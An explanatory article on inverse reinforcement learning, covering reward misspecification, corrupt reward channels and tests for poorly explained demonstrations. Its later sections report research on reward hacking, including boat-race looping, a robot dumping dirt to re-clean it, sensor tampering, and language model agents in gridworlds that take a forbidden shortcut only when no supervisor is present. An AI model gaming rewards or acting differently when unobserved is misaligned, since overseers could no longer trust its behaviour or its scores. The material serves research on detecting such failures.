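# Detecting reward corruption and value misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning

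## Inverse reinforcement learning and how an inferred reward can be wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The agent may be an animal, a commuter, a person showing a robot how to clean, or a computer program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies a reward, a number that scores each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. That works for chess, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, but less well for cleaning a table, because nobody has a formula for a clean table. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey attempts to learn such rewards from demonstrations. The largest application they know of fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of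 recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

An inferred reward is a guess about something nobody observed directly, and it can be wrong in several different ways. These errors are easiest to tell apart in an environment small enough to work through by hand.

### A robot with two rooms

A cleaning robot works in a flat with a kitchen and a bathroom. At each time step it is in one of the two rooms, which are the *states*. It has two *actions*, stay and move. The *transition dynamics* are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. Here, "stay" always keeps the robot where it is and "move" always takes it to the other room. The owner cares about the kitchen floor, so the *true reward*, which expresses what the owner wants, is 1 for each step in the kitchen and 0 for each step in the bathroom. A *discount factor*, here 0.9, shrinks later rewards, so a reward of 1 counts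 as 0.9 if it comes one step later, 0.81 if two steps later, and so on. Together these make a Markov decision process, the standard formal setting for inverse reinforcement learning.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the robot can expect from that state on. The best policy in the flat is to stay in the kitchen and to move there from the bathroom. Under this policy, the kitchen has value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the bathroom has value 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

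Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In the kitchen, staying is worth 10 and moving is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. In the bathroom, moving is worth 9 and staying is worth 8.1. The right action is therefore worth 0.9 more than the wrong one in either room. In general, this gap is 0.9 times the difference between the two rooms' rewards, and a watcher who sees only choices between staying and moving can learn about the rewards only through this gap.

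### From behaviour back to reward

Now suppose the robot does not know the reward. The owner drives the robot around by remote control, and the robot logs the rooms and actions. The owner is the *demonstrator*, whose behaviour supplies the evidence, and the robot is the *learner*. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as finding the reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal.

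Optimality is one possible *behavioural model*, meaning an assumed rule that links a reward to behaviour. Every method needs such a rule, since without one a log of actions implies nothing about reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count three as standard. The optimality model is the strictest: a single careless step by the owner contradicts it. Most later work therefore allows for mistakes, commonly through *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability

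P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but every action has some chance. The number β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 the owner presses buttons at random. At β = 1 the owner makes the right choice in the flat 71 percent of the time, and at β = 5 about 99 percent. (Some authors call β a temperature, which is confusing, because a higher β means fewer mistakes.)

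The third model, *maximum causal entropy*, assumes that the demonstrator's policy maximises expected discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy of the action probabilities in each state. The resulting formula is almost the same as Boltzmann's, but the action values differ. A Boltzmann demonstrator evaluates each action as if it would make no mistakes afterwards, whereas a maximum causal entropy demonstrator takes its later randomness into account. Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with a choice between two train routes. One is direct, and the other is slightly faster but only if the traveller catches every connection. A traveller who expects to make occasional mistakes has reason to take the direct train. In the two-room flat, the two models give the same policy when β equals one over the weight on entropy, because the robot can be in either room after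 one step, wherever it starts.

Rawat and Rust explain that economists also derive the same formula for people who choose perfectly but respond to things the observer cannot see. What looks like noise in the log may therefore be a preference that the learner's description of the world leaves out.

None of these models singles out one reward. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), therefore compute a probability for every candidate. They start from a *prior*, the probability of each reward function before seeing any behaviour. The *likelihood* is the probability that the behavioural model gives to the logged actions if that reward is the true one. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that everything sums to one gives the *posterior*:

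P(R | log) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Suppose the robot considers only two candidates, "kitchen 1, bathroom 0" and the reverse, and gives each a prior of 0.5. With β = 1, a single "stay" in the kitchen has probability 0.71 under the first candidate and 0.29 under the second, so the posterior for the first rises to 0.71. After five such steps, the posterior is 0.99.

The prior can encode knowledge about the task. A prior that favours rewards near zero suits tasks in which most states hardly matter, and one with peaks at both extremes suits tasks with a few goal states. When a single reward estimate is needed, Ramachandran and Amir recommend the posterior mean, and they prove that acting optimally for that mean reward minimises the average loss of value. In their simulations, on random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, the estimates were closer to the true reward than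 those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. However, the demonstrators were simulated agents that did pursue reward, which is the assumption most in doubt when the demonstrators are people. In addition, if the prior assigns a reward zero probability, no amount of evidence can raise its posterior probability above zero.

### When the human knows that the robot is learning

So far the owner has driven the robot as if it were not watching. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argue that this describes teaching poorly. They also point out that a learner should not simply adopt the reward it infers as its own. If a person's behaviour in the morning shows that they want coffee, the robot should fetch them coffee, not start seeking coffee for itself.

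They propose a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff, given by the human's reward function, but only the human knows the function. Both do best if the robot learns the function and the human helps it do so.

A small example from the paper shows why this changes what the human should do. The human can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Acting alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that treats this choice as expert behaviour will infer that staples matter much more and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better by making one of each, which loses 0.02 in the demonstration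 but gains 4.1 afterwards.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards. The robot had less regret (lost less reward) after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert demonstrations. The researchers conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour on purpose. These departures help the robot learn, but a robot that infers the reward by assuming expert behaviour will have the wrong model of the human when the human is teaching this way.

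### Four ways to get the wrong reward

The evidence itself may be false. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a house robot that steps into the shower, short-circuits its reward sensor and receives the maximum reading from then on. The *observed reward*, the signal that reaches the learner, no longer matches the true reward. Their formal model of corrupt rewards also covers inverse reinforcement learning, where a learner may systematically mistake what its supervisor does in some state for a wish to stay there.

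Suppose the owner drives the robot out of the flat's bathroom at once and keeps it in the kitchen for fifteen steps. All sixteen choices favour the kitchen. But steam has jammed the location sensor, which keeps reporting "bathroom" for ten steps after the robot has left. The log therefore contains ten decisions to stay in the bathroom, one to leave it and five to stay in the kitchen. With β = 1, the reward that best fits this log is 0.57 higher for the bathroom than for the kitchen. The bathroom is a *corrupt state*, meaning a state in which the learner receives systematically false evidence about reward. Repeating the demonstration does not help, because each repetition adds the same false entries.

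The remaining errors can occur even with a perfect log. Two of them are forms of *misspecification*, a mismatch between the learner's assumptions and the facts.

One such assumption concerns which rewards are possible. Suppose the owner values time in the kitchen only while the floor is dirty. The robot stays there for five steps until the floor is clean, then goes to the bathroom and stays there for five more. A learner that allows rewards to depend only on the room counts five choices for the kitchen and six for the bathroom, and infers that the owner is close to indifferent. But the owner had a definite preference at every step. No reward in the learner's set could express it, so the best fit is a compromise between two situations that the learner cannot distinguish. Rawat and Rust treat gaps of this kind as inevitable with real demonstrations. Skalse and Abate cite a result that, under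 certain assumptions, optimising a reward that omits some relevant features may lead to an outcome that is arbitrarily bad by the full reward.

The other assumption is the behavioural model, and the damage depends greatly on which part of it is wrong. If the owner has β = 5 and the learner assumes β = 1, the learner attributes the owner's consistent choices to a stronger preference and infers a reward difference of 5 between the rooms instead of 1. The scale is wrong, but the robot still goes to the kitchen. A mistake about the dynamics can do more damage. If the bathroom door is locked but the learner assumes it is open, a log with twenty steps of staying in the bathroom leads it to infer a strong liking for the bathroom. Those steps contain no information about reward, because staying and trying to leave have the same value when the door is locked.

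The locked door is a drastic case, but Skalse and Abate prove that even slight errors in the assumed transition dynamics or discount factor can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Human behaviour also departs from the standard models in known ways. People tend to discount the future hyperbolically, with a preference for the present that the usual constant factor does not capture, and they are often sensitive to risk. Everitt and colleagues mention a human who systematically chooses badly in some situations, and they suggest analysing that separately from sensor faults. Unlike a sensor fault, which depends on where the learner is when it receives the evidence, the human's bad choices distort the evidence wherever the learner is.

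Finally, even if the log is accurate and every assumption is correct, the inferred reward may still be wrong because several rewards fit the behaviour equally well. If the owner is optimal and always chooses the kitchen, a reward of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the alternative explains the behaviour, but so do 100 and 0, or 1 and 0.99. So does a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell called this ambiguity degeneracy. The usual term for the missing property is *identifiability*, the extent to which behaviour determines a single reward function. More observations of the same kind do not resolve the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

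Skalse and Abate show that, for the standard behavioural models, this ambiguity is harmless as long as the learner uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. It can matter when the environment changes. In the original flat, the candidates "1 and 0" and "1 and 0.99" both send the robot to the kitchen. With a staircase between the rooms, each attempt to move carries a 10 percent chance of a fall that ends all further reward. Under the first candidate, the robot in the bathroom should still go to the kitchen, since moving is worth 8.1 and staying is worth nothing. Under the second, it should stay, since staying is worth 9.9 and moving only 9.09. A learner that had settled on the wrong candidate would therefore behave correctly in the original flat and make the wrong choice only after the staircase was added.

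### The learner's question and the auditor's question

All of these examples assume a learner that is meant to serve the demonstrator and has to check whether its own picture of human values is corrupt. The true reward is in the demonstrator's head, and any difference between it and the inferred reward is a fault in the inference. How closely the two must match depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate note that a reward that misstates a person's intentions can be adequate for a system that only has to imitate that person, provided it helps the imitation, but not for a system that has to understand what the person wants.

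An *auditor*, by contrast, infers the reward of a trained AI system in order to judge that system. The system is now the demonstrator, and the auditor wants to know whether it engages in *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the measure was meant to track. In a well-known case, which Everitt and colleagues use as their first example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. An auditor who studied that agent should infer a high reward for hitting targets and little or none for finishing, which would be a correct inference of a faulty reward.

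Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for the act of cleaning up dirt. The best policy is then to dump the dirt and clean it up again, repeatedly. Suppose the robot in the kitchen alternates between cleaning and dumping, and receives 1 for every clean-up. Starting from a dirty floor, it collects a discounted total of 5.26, compared with 1 for cleaning once and stopping. But the owner wanted a clean floor. If the reward is instead 1 for each step with a clean floor, the dumping policy earns 4.74, while cleaning once and stopping earns 9.

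An auditor who infers that a robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, rather than for having clean floors, has succeeded and has found a reason to withdraw the robot. A second robot that treated the first as a trusted demonstrator would infer the same reward and then start dumping dirt. The learner therefore needs a demonstrator whose reward is worth copying, as well as an accurate inference. The auditor does not need such a demonstrator but does need an independent statement of what the system was for, because the inferred reward does not show whether it is good or bad. The auditor can also make the errors described above. A reward for dumping dirt would produce the same alternation between dumping and cleaning as a reward for cleaning it up, and watching the robot for longer in the same kitchen would not reveal which reward it had.

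## Why corruption cannot be detected without assumptions

When steam jammed the location sensor in the flat, anyone who knew where the robot had been could see the mistake, but the robot had only its log. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent in that position can never work out that some of its evidence is false, however long it watches, unless it starts out knowing something about where the evidence can be wrong or how much of it can be wrong.

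### The corrupt reward model

Their model, the *corrupt reward Markov decision process*, keeps the usual states, actions and transition dynamics and gives each state s a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. It adds a *corruption function* C_s for each state, which turns the true reward into the observed one:

observed reward in s = C_s(R(s)).

C_s leaves the reward unchanged where the sensor works. In the shower, where the house robot short-circuits its sensor, C_s turns any true reward into 1. Unlike ordinary noise, this error does not average out over many readings.

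The agent chooses its actions from the states, actions and observed rewards so far. Its *regret* counts only true reward:

regret = expected true reward of the best policy − expected true reward of the agent's policy,

where the best policy is the one that someone who knew the environment would choose. The agent knows only that its environment belongs to some class of possible environments. Its *worst-case regret* is its regret in whichever member of that class it handles worst.

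### Two flats with the same readings

Suppose the flat has a kitchen and a shower room, all rewards are 0 or 1, and the robot reads 1 in both rooms. Two quite different flats would produce these readings.

| | True reward, kitchen | True reward, shower room | Room with the false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 1 | 0 | Shower room |
| Flat B | 0 | 1 | Kitchen |

If the robot spends seven of its next ten steps in the kitchen, it collects 7 out of a possible 10 in flat A, a regret of 3, and 3 out of 10 in flat B, a regret of 7. Any other split also gives two regrets that add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. The lowest regret the robot can guarantee is therefore 5, which it gets by dividing its time equally. The worst possible regret is 10.

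Everitt and colleagues' *no-free-lunch theorem* generalises this. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, then the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the maximum. The proof builds a mirror image of each environment. It replaces each true reward R(s) with 1 − R(s), and each corruption function with one that reverses this change before doing what the old one did:

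C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x), so that C⁻_s(1 − R(s)) = C_s(R(s)).

The observed rewards are therefore identical in the two environments, and any policy visits the same states with the same probabilities in both. The true reward for each visit is R(s) in the original and 1 − R(s) in the mirror. If a policy's total true reward over t steps is G in the original, it is t − G in the mirror.

Now let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the original. The highest total in the mirror is then t − m, which gives

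regret in the original = M − G,

regret in the mirror = (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

These add up to M − m for every policy, so one of them is at least half of M − m. M − m is also the most regret any policy can have in the original, so applying the argument to the environment where M − m is largest completes the proof.

The argument also covers policies that randomise, explore or come to discount high readings. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a robot that leaves the shower to bake cakes has just as much reason to doubt the reward for cakes as the reward it observed in the shower. They do not find the theorem surprising, because observed and true reward are effectively unconnected when the class contains every corruption function. The theorem is useful because it shows that the robot needs knowledge that rules out one of the two flats.

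### The same problem with human choices and automatic checks

In inverse reinforcement learning, the unknown link is the behavioural model, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call a *planner*. They extended the theorem to this case in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. If any planner is possible, any reward fits any behaviour. An owner who always drives the robot to the kitchen may want it there and choose well, or want it in the bathroom and always choose the worst action. This ambiguity may remain even if the learner watches the owner in many environments, unlike the ambiguity between rewards of 1 and 0 and rewards of 1 and 0.99.

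A preference for simple explanations does little to rule out the second owner, however absurd that owner seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so the perverse owner is about as simple as the sensible one. Worse, some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as an owner with no preferences and a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless. This argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language and they have to assume a "reasonable" one. Still, anyone who hopes that a general preference for simplicity will replace assumptions about people has to show that it can.

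The problem also arises with automatic checks. Developers often train language models with a *verifier*, a program that gives a reward of 1 if an answer passes and 0 if it fails. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so a reward of 0 always means the answer is wrong. Even then, the full training record, including every response, verdict and gradient, has the same probability distribution whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. Any detector based on that record is therefore equally likely to raise an alarm in either case.

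They also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. At the end of training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. When the researchers labeled a random quarter of the accepted answers as correct or incorrect and used these labels to adjust the training, 95.2 percent of the model's answers were correct. They had taught the model some cheating answers beforehand, so the experiment tests whether training amplifies cheating, not whether a model discovers it.

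Such outside checks can distinguish the mirror-image explanations, though an agent may still use them poorly. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tested language models on a game with two buttons and a scorekeeper. When the reported payouts flip, either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has begun to report the opposite of every result. Both explanations produce identical histories, but one independently verified result shows which is true, because a scorekeeper who starts lying in this game never stops. Given that result, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 caught every lying scorekeeper, but it also called an honest one a liar 38 percent of the time when nothing had changed. The models tested were older and had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so the error rates may not carry over to newer ones.

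### Assumptions about where corruption can occur

Everitt and colleagues base all their positive results on an assumption they call *limited reward corruption*. It has two parts:

- The designers know of a set of safe states, in which the observed reward is always the true reward. These might be states in which the robot is back in the laboratory.
- Among the remaining *risky* states, at most q are corrupt.

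In the two-room flat, the choice between these matters a great deal. If the robot knows only that at most one room is corrupt, it can rule out a flat in which both rooms are worth 0, but not flat A or flat B. If it knows that the kitchen is safe, it can rule out flat B. It can then stay in the kitchen with no regret without knowing whether the shower sensor works, so acting well can take less knowledge than detecting corruption.

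Everitt and colleagues reject the assumption that observed and true reward never differ by more than some small amount, because their own examples violate it. A broken sensor, for instance, can report the maximum reward in a state worth nothing. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) instead limits the total number of corruptions, C, over the whole of training. The regret guarantee gets worse as C grows, but for a fixed C the average loss shrinks towards zero as training continues. This assumption fits a temporary glitch but not the shower, where every visit adds another false reading, so the number of corruptions grows without limit if the robot stays there.

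Everitt and colleagues then make the agent's task easier still by assuming that it can get from any state to any other and stay in any of them. They also assume that good states are common: for any threshold δ, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. With ten risky states, for example, at most five can have a true reward below 0.5. This excludes hopeless cases in which the only good state looks worthless because its sensor is broken. They acknowledge that real environments seldom let an agent stay put and keep collecting reward, but these generous assumptions make it hard to blame an agent's failure on its environment.

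### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

One approach is to build an agent that maximises the expected true reward rather than the readings. It starts with a prior over possible environments and treats each reading as evidence about the true reward. Everitt and colleagues regard cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as one way to build such an agent. The agent would leave the shower if it inferred that the shower sensor was broken.

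They prove that this agent can nevertheless do as badly as one that simply maximises observed reward. For n risky states, of which two or more may be corrupt, there is a class of environments that meets all the assumptions above and in which both agents have a long-run average regret of

1 − 1/n.

For ten risky states that is 0.9 per step, when the most anyone can earn is 1. (The shorter conference version by Everitt and colleagues has the total number of states in place of n, but the proof counts risky states.)

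Suppose a robot can move directly between any two of ten rooms, whose sensors read 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. At most two sensors are faulty, and any safe rooms are worth only 0.1, so retreating to one would not help. After visiting every room, the robot settles on the one it believes is best, say the one that reads 1.0. But the readings would be the same if that room were really worth 0.1 and the room that reads 0.1 were really worth 1.0. Only two sensors would be wrong, and good rooms would be as common as if every reading were correct. The robot would have the same evidence and make the same choice, so at every step it would get 0.9 less than the best room offers.

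Distrusting high readings does not help. If the prior leads the robot to prefer the room that reads 0.6, that reading is false in another possible flat. The proof requires only that the robot end up preferring one room to all the others in at least one of the environments. Almost all priors meet this condition, although some very evenly balanced ones do not.

This is a worst-case result and does not show that such an agent usually fails. If the swapped flat has a probability of 1 percent and the robot's prior reflects that, the expected loss from it is only 0.009 per step. However, which states are corrupt is related to what agents look for. In Everitt and colleagues' examples, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, and searching widely for high readings makes an agent more likely to find broken sensors.

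A simulation by the same researchers illustrates this for an agent that maximises observed reward. On a grid of 25 tiles, goal tiles gave a reward of 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1, but one tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. After a million steps with one goal tile, it averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward below 0.01. It would have earned more than ten times as much true reward by standing on an empty tile. With four goal tiles, its average true reward was still below 0.01.

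Everitt and colleagues propose two remedies. One is decoupled feedback, in which the agent receives evidence in one state about the reward of another. The other is quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among many high-reward options.

### Language model agents in gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, looked for the same gap between observed and true reward in language models. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. Each environment has an observed reward and a hidden one that expresses what the designer wanted. In the Absent Supervisor environment, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile. The hidden reward always penalizes taking the shortcut, but the observed reward penalizes it only when a supervisor is present.

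Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 in observed reward there and 13.4 in hidden reward. In a boat race, where the aim is to complete laps, it got stuck stepping back and forth between two cells. Çağatan and Zhao describe these results as specification gaming, but the prompts showed the models only the grid and the available moves, so the models could hardly have been exploiting a reward they had not seen. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps in the boat race and beat GPT-5-mini on both measures. It also scored well in a test of whether agents accept being switched off, but only because it mistook the off-switch tile for an object to collect.

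Their training experiments are better evidence. They used reinforcement learning to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, the models scored badly on both observed and hidden reward and showed no comparable gap. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 in observed reward and 25 in hidden reward in Absent Supervisor. In the boat race, the two larger models went back and forth, which earned about 22 in observed reward and close to 0 in hidden reward. Completing laps would have earned about 50 in hidden reward. Budget limits ended the 14-billion-parameter runs in these two environments before they had fully converged. Finer-grained credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer memory of past moves did not close the gap in the environments where the researchers tried them.

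Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration, in which the models find a rewarding shortcut and never try the safe route. Poor exploration probably contributed, but better exploration could not have solved the problem in Absent Supervisor. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) reports that the safe detour earns 41 in both observed and hidden reward. The shortcut earns an observed reward of 47 when the supervisor is away and 17 when the supervisor is present, and its hidden reward is 17 in both cases. If the supervisor is present half the time, always taking the detour averages 41 on both measures, while taking it only under supervision averages 44 in observed reward and 29 in hidden reward. An agent that had explored every route would therefore learn to take the detour only when the supervisor is present.

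Gallego tested newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote rules for themselves after each round of attempts. In a task where the quickest route pushes a box irreversibly into a corner, both models took that route when they received only the observed reward, with median scores of 45 observed and 35 hidden. When they also received a one-bit warning after each dangerous step, the median run scored 43 on both measures. Gallego also reports that reflecting on reward alone led Claude into reward hacking in the boat race. But Claude's median observed reward also fell, from 10 without reflection to −5, so this looks more like bad play than reward hacking.

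The warnings came from a program with access to the hidden reward. Like the verified result in the scorekeeper game, they supplied information that the observed reward did not contain. Anyone using this method outside a gridworld needs another way to recognise a dangerous step.

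## Testing whether any reward explains the behaviour

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning returns an answer even when no candidate reward fits the behaviour well. The candidates' posterior probabilities always add up to one, so a candidate can reach 99 percent merely because the others fit even worse. The first check on an inferred reward is therefore whether any reward the learner considered fits the behaviour well. The learner can run this check using only its own log, without safe states or verified labels. Relying only on the log also means that the check cannot catch every error, because the perverse owner who always picks the worst action fits a log as well as the sensible owner does.

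### Estimating the noise along with the reward

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) tests whether any candidate reward explains the behaviour by estimating β, the number that sets how reliable a Boltzmann demonstrator is. Most methods fix β in advance, but this one estimates it jointly with the reward. The estimate is high under a reward that explains the behaviour, because the demonstrator looks reliable under that reward. When no candidate explains the behaviour, the demonstrator looks erratic under all of them, so β is low for every candidate. The paper calls the estimated β *situational confidence*.

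Their version of the Boltzmann model uses costs instead of rewards, and whole trajectories instead of single actions. The cost of a trajectory x is θ·Φ(x), where Φ(x) lists measured features such as the length of the path and θ gives the weight of each feature. The demonstrator chooses x with probability

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β · θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β · θ·Φ(x′)),

where the sum runs over all the trajectories x′ that the demonstrator could have chosen. The learner then updates its prior as before, but over pairs of θ and β.

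The squares of the weights must add up to one. Otherwise the learner could double all the weights and halve β without changing any probability, and the size of β would be arbitrary. The learner raises an alarm if the most probable β lies below some threshold for every θ.

Suppose the owner drives the cleaning robot from the kitchen to its charging dock and can take any of three routes. The robot measures each route's length and how much carpet it crosses, but has no feature for the loose cables that lie across two of the routes.

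| Route | Length | Carpet | Cables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Living room | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Bedrooms | 4 | 3 | No |

The robot considers two candidate rewards, "only length matters" and "only carpet matters", and three values of β (0, 1 and 3). All six combinations start equally probable. The owner takes the bedroom route, which is the worst route under both candidates. At β = 0, every route has a probability of 1/3 under either candidate. At β = 3, the bedroom route has a probability of 0.0001 if only length matters and 0.0024 if only carpet matters.

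A learner with β fixed at 3 would compare only the last two numbers and conclude with 95 percent probability that the owner wants to spare the carpet, even though the owner's route crossed more carpet than any other. The learner that estimates β assigns 84 percent probability to β = 0 after one such trip and 99 percent after three, and it stays evenly split between length and carpet. If the owner had taken the hall three times, the same calculation would have given 96 percent probability to length, with 3 as the most probable β.

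At β = 0, a demonstration gives the learner no information about the reward, so the learner keeps its prior. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could then stop and ask, or disregard the input and continue its task. Because β depends on the units of the features, they recommend using a few simulated demonstrations to set the alarm threshold.

### Trials with a robot arm

In a test of the method, twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf down to a table, past a laptop. The learner had three features: motion efficiency, distance to the table and distance from the laptop. It compared 19 weightings of these features and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

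The method gave the results it should in both tasks. When the participants tried to protect the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weighting. In the other two, the person brought the cup too close to the laptop. When all twelve were combined, the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration. When the participants tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the learner had no feature for, β was low under every weighting.

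Two further tests went less well. In the first, which used a different starting position, some of the people protecting their clothes also happened to avoid the laptop, and from one of these demonstrations the learner inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. In the second, participants tried to keep the cup close to the table, a distance the learner did measure. The optimal trajectory drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked poorly explained, although the learner inferred the right weighting from all twelve together.

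Bobu and colleagues also adapted the method to people who push the arm while it is moving. The learner computes the smallest push u* that would have changed the known features as much as the actual push u did, and estimates

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight the person puts on effort. Someone who twists the cup upright may also lower the arm slightly, but twisting is a wasteful way to lower an arm, so β comes out low. In a study with twelve more participants, this version had significantly lower regret than a fixed β when people were correcting something the learner did not measure, and about the same regret otherwise. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes, though they did not rate the robot as significantly better at the task or at understanding what they wanted. The method did need some outside help: to turn β into a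 probability that a push was explicable, the learner used earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers had dictated.

### What a poor fit and a good fit leave open

A low β does not show whether the reward is missing a feature or the Boltzmann model is faulty, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge. The people who lowered the cup gradually may have wanted a smooth motion, which would be a missing feature, or they may have wanted the cup near the table and been poor at getting it there.

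The behavioural model can account for much of the misfit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) drops the usual assumption that people plan over the whole future and lets the depth of planning vary with the situation. On episodes held out from training, this raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 55 to 65 percent for 52 people crossing a simulated road, and from 63 to 72 percent for 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The learned reward was consistent with the standard method's. Some of the standard method's prediction error therefore came from its assumption about planning rather than from missing reward features.

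A good fit doesn't guarantee that the reward is correct either, and Bobu and colleagues regard this as perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. Suppose the cleaning robot also considers the candidate "the owner likes the bedrooms", which gives the bedroom route a cost of 0 and the others a cost of 1. At β = 3 this candidate predicts each bedroom trip with 91 percent probability. The method therefore raises no alarm, and the robot keeps going through the bedrooms after the owner has tidied the cables away. A single trip through the hall on a day without cables would count heavily against this candidate, which gives such a trip a probability of under 5 percent. The richer the set of candidates, the more numerous and varied the demonstrations must be to reveal that a candidate is wrong.

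### Measuring how much the record leaves out

Suppose doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If the hospital's records omit blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning will conclude that B has the higher reward and that the doctors choose badly 25 percent of the time. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to argue that we should instead assume the doctors chose almost optimally and ask how much information the records must be missing.

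They give each trajectory n an unknown quantity zₙ, which stands for everything the demonstrator knew and the record omits. They then look for the smallest such quantities that make the recorded actions look optimal:

minimise Σ ‖zₙ‖ subject to Σ ‖aₙₜ − π*(zₙ, xₙₜ)‖ ≤ ζ.

xₙₜ and aₙₜ are the recorded observation and action at step t, π* is the optimal policy under the inferred reward, and ζ is the tolerated mismatch. The aim is to measure the gap in the record, and z does not reconstruct the missing facts.

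In practice, the method makes the change by adjusting the reward. It first fits one reward to all trajectories in the usual way and freezes it. It then adds bonuses and penalties to each trajectory separately, for particular actions in particular regions of the recorded states, and keeps them as few and as small as it can. Each bonus or penalty counts once per trajectory, however many decisions it affects, because a single missing fact about a patient can influence a whole course of treatment.

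Benac and colleagues tried this on simulated navigation, a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, and real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. The navigation percentages below cover only the places where the hidden information matters.

| Task | Hidden or recorded information | Actions matched, shared reward only | Actions matched, with changes | Average size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
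| Navigation | One hidden fact, one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation | One hidden fact, two turns | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Two hidden facts, two turns | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy | All recorded except one weak predictor | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Chemotherapy | Time and two tissue measurements recorded | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy | Only time recorded | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
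| Intensive care | Time and 14 clinical variables recorded | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors recorded | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Only time recorded | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

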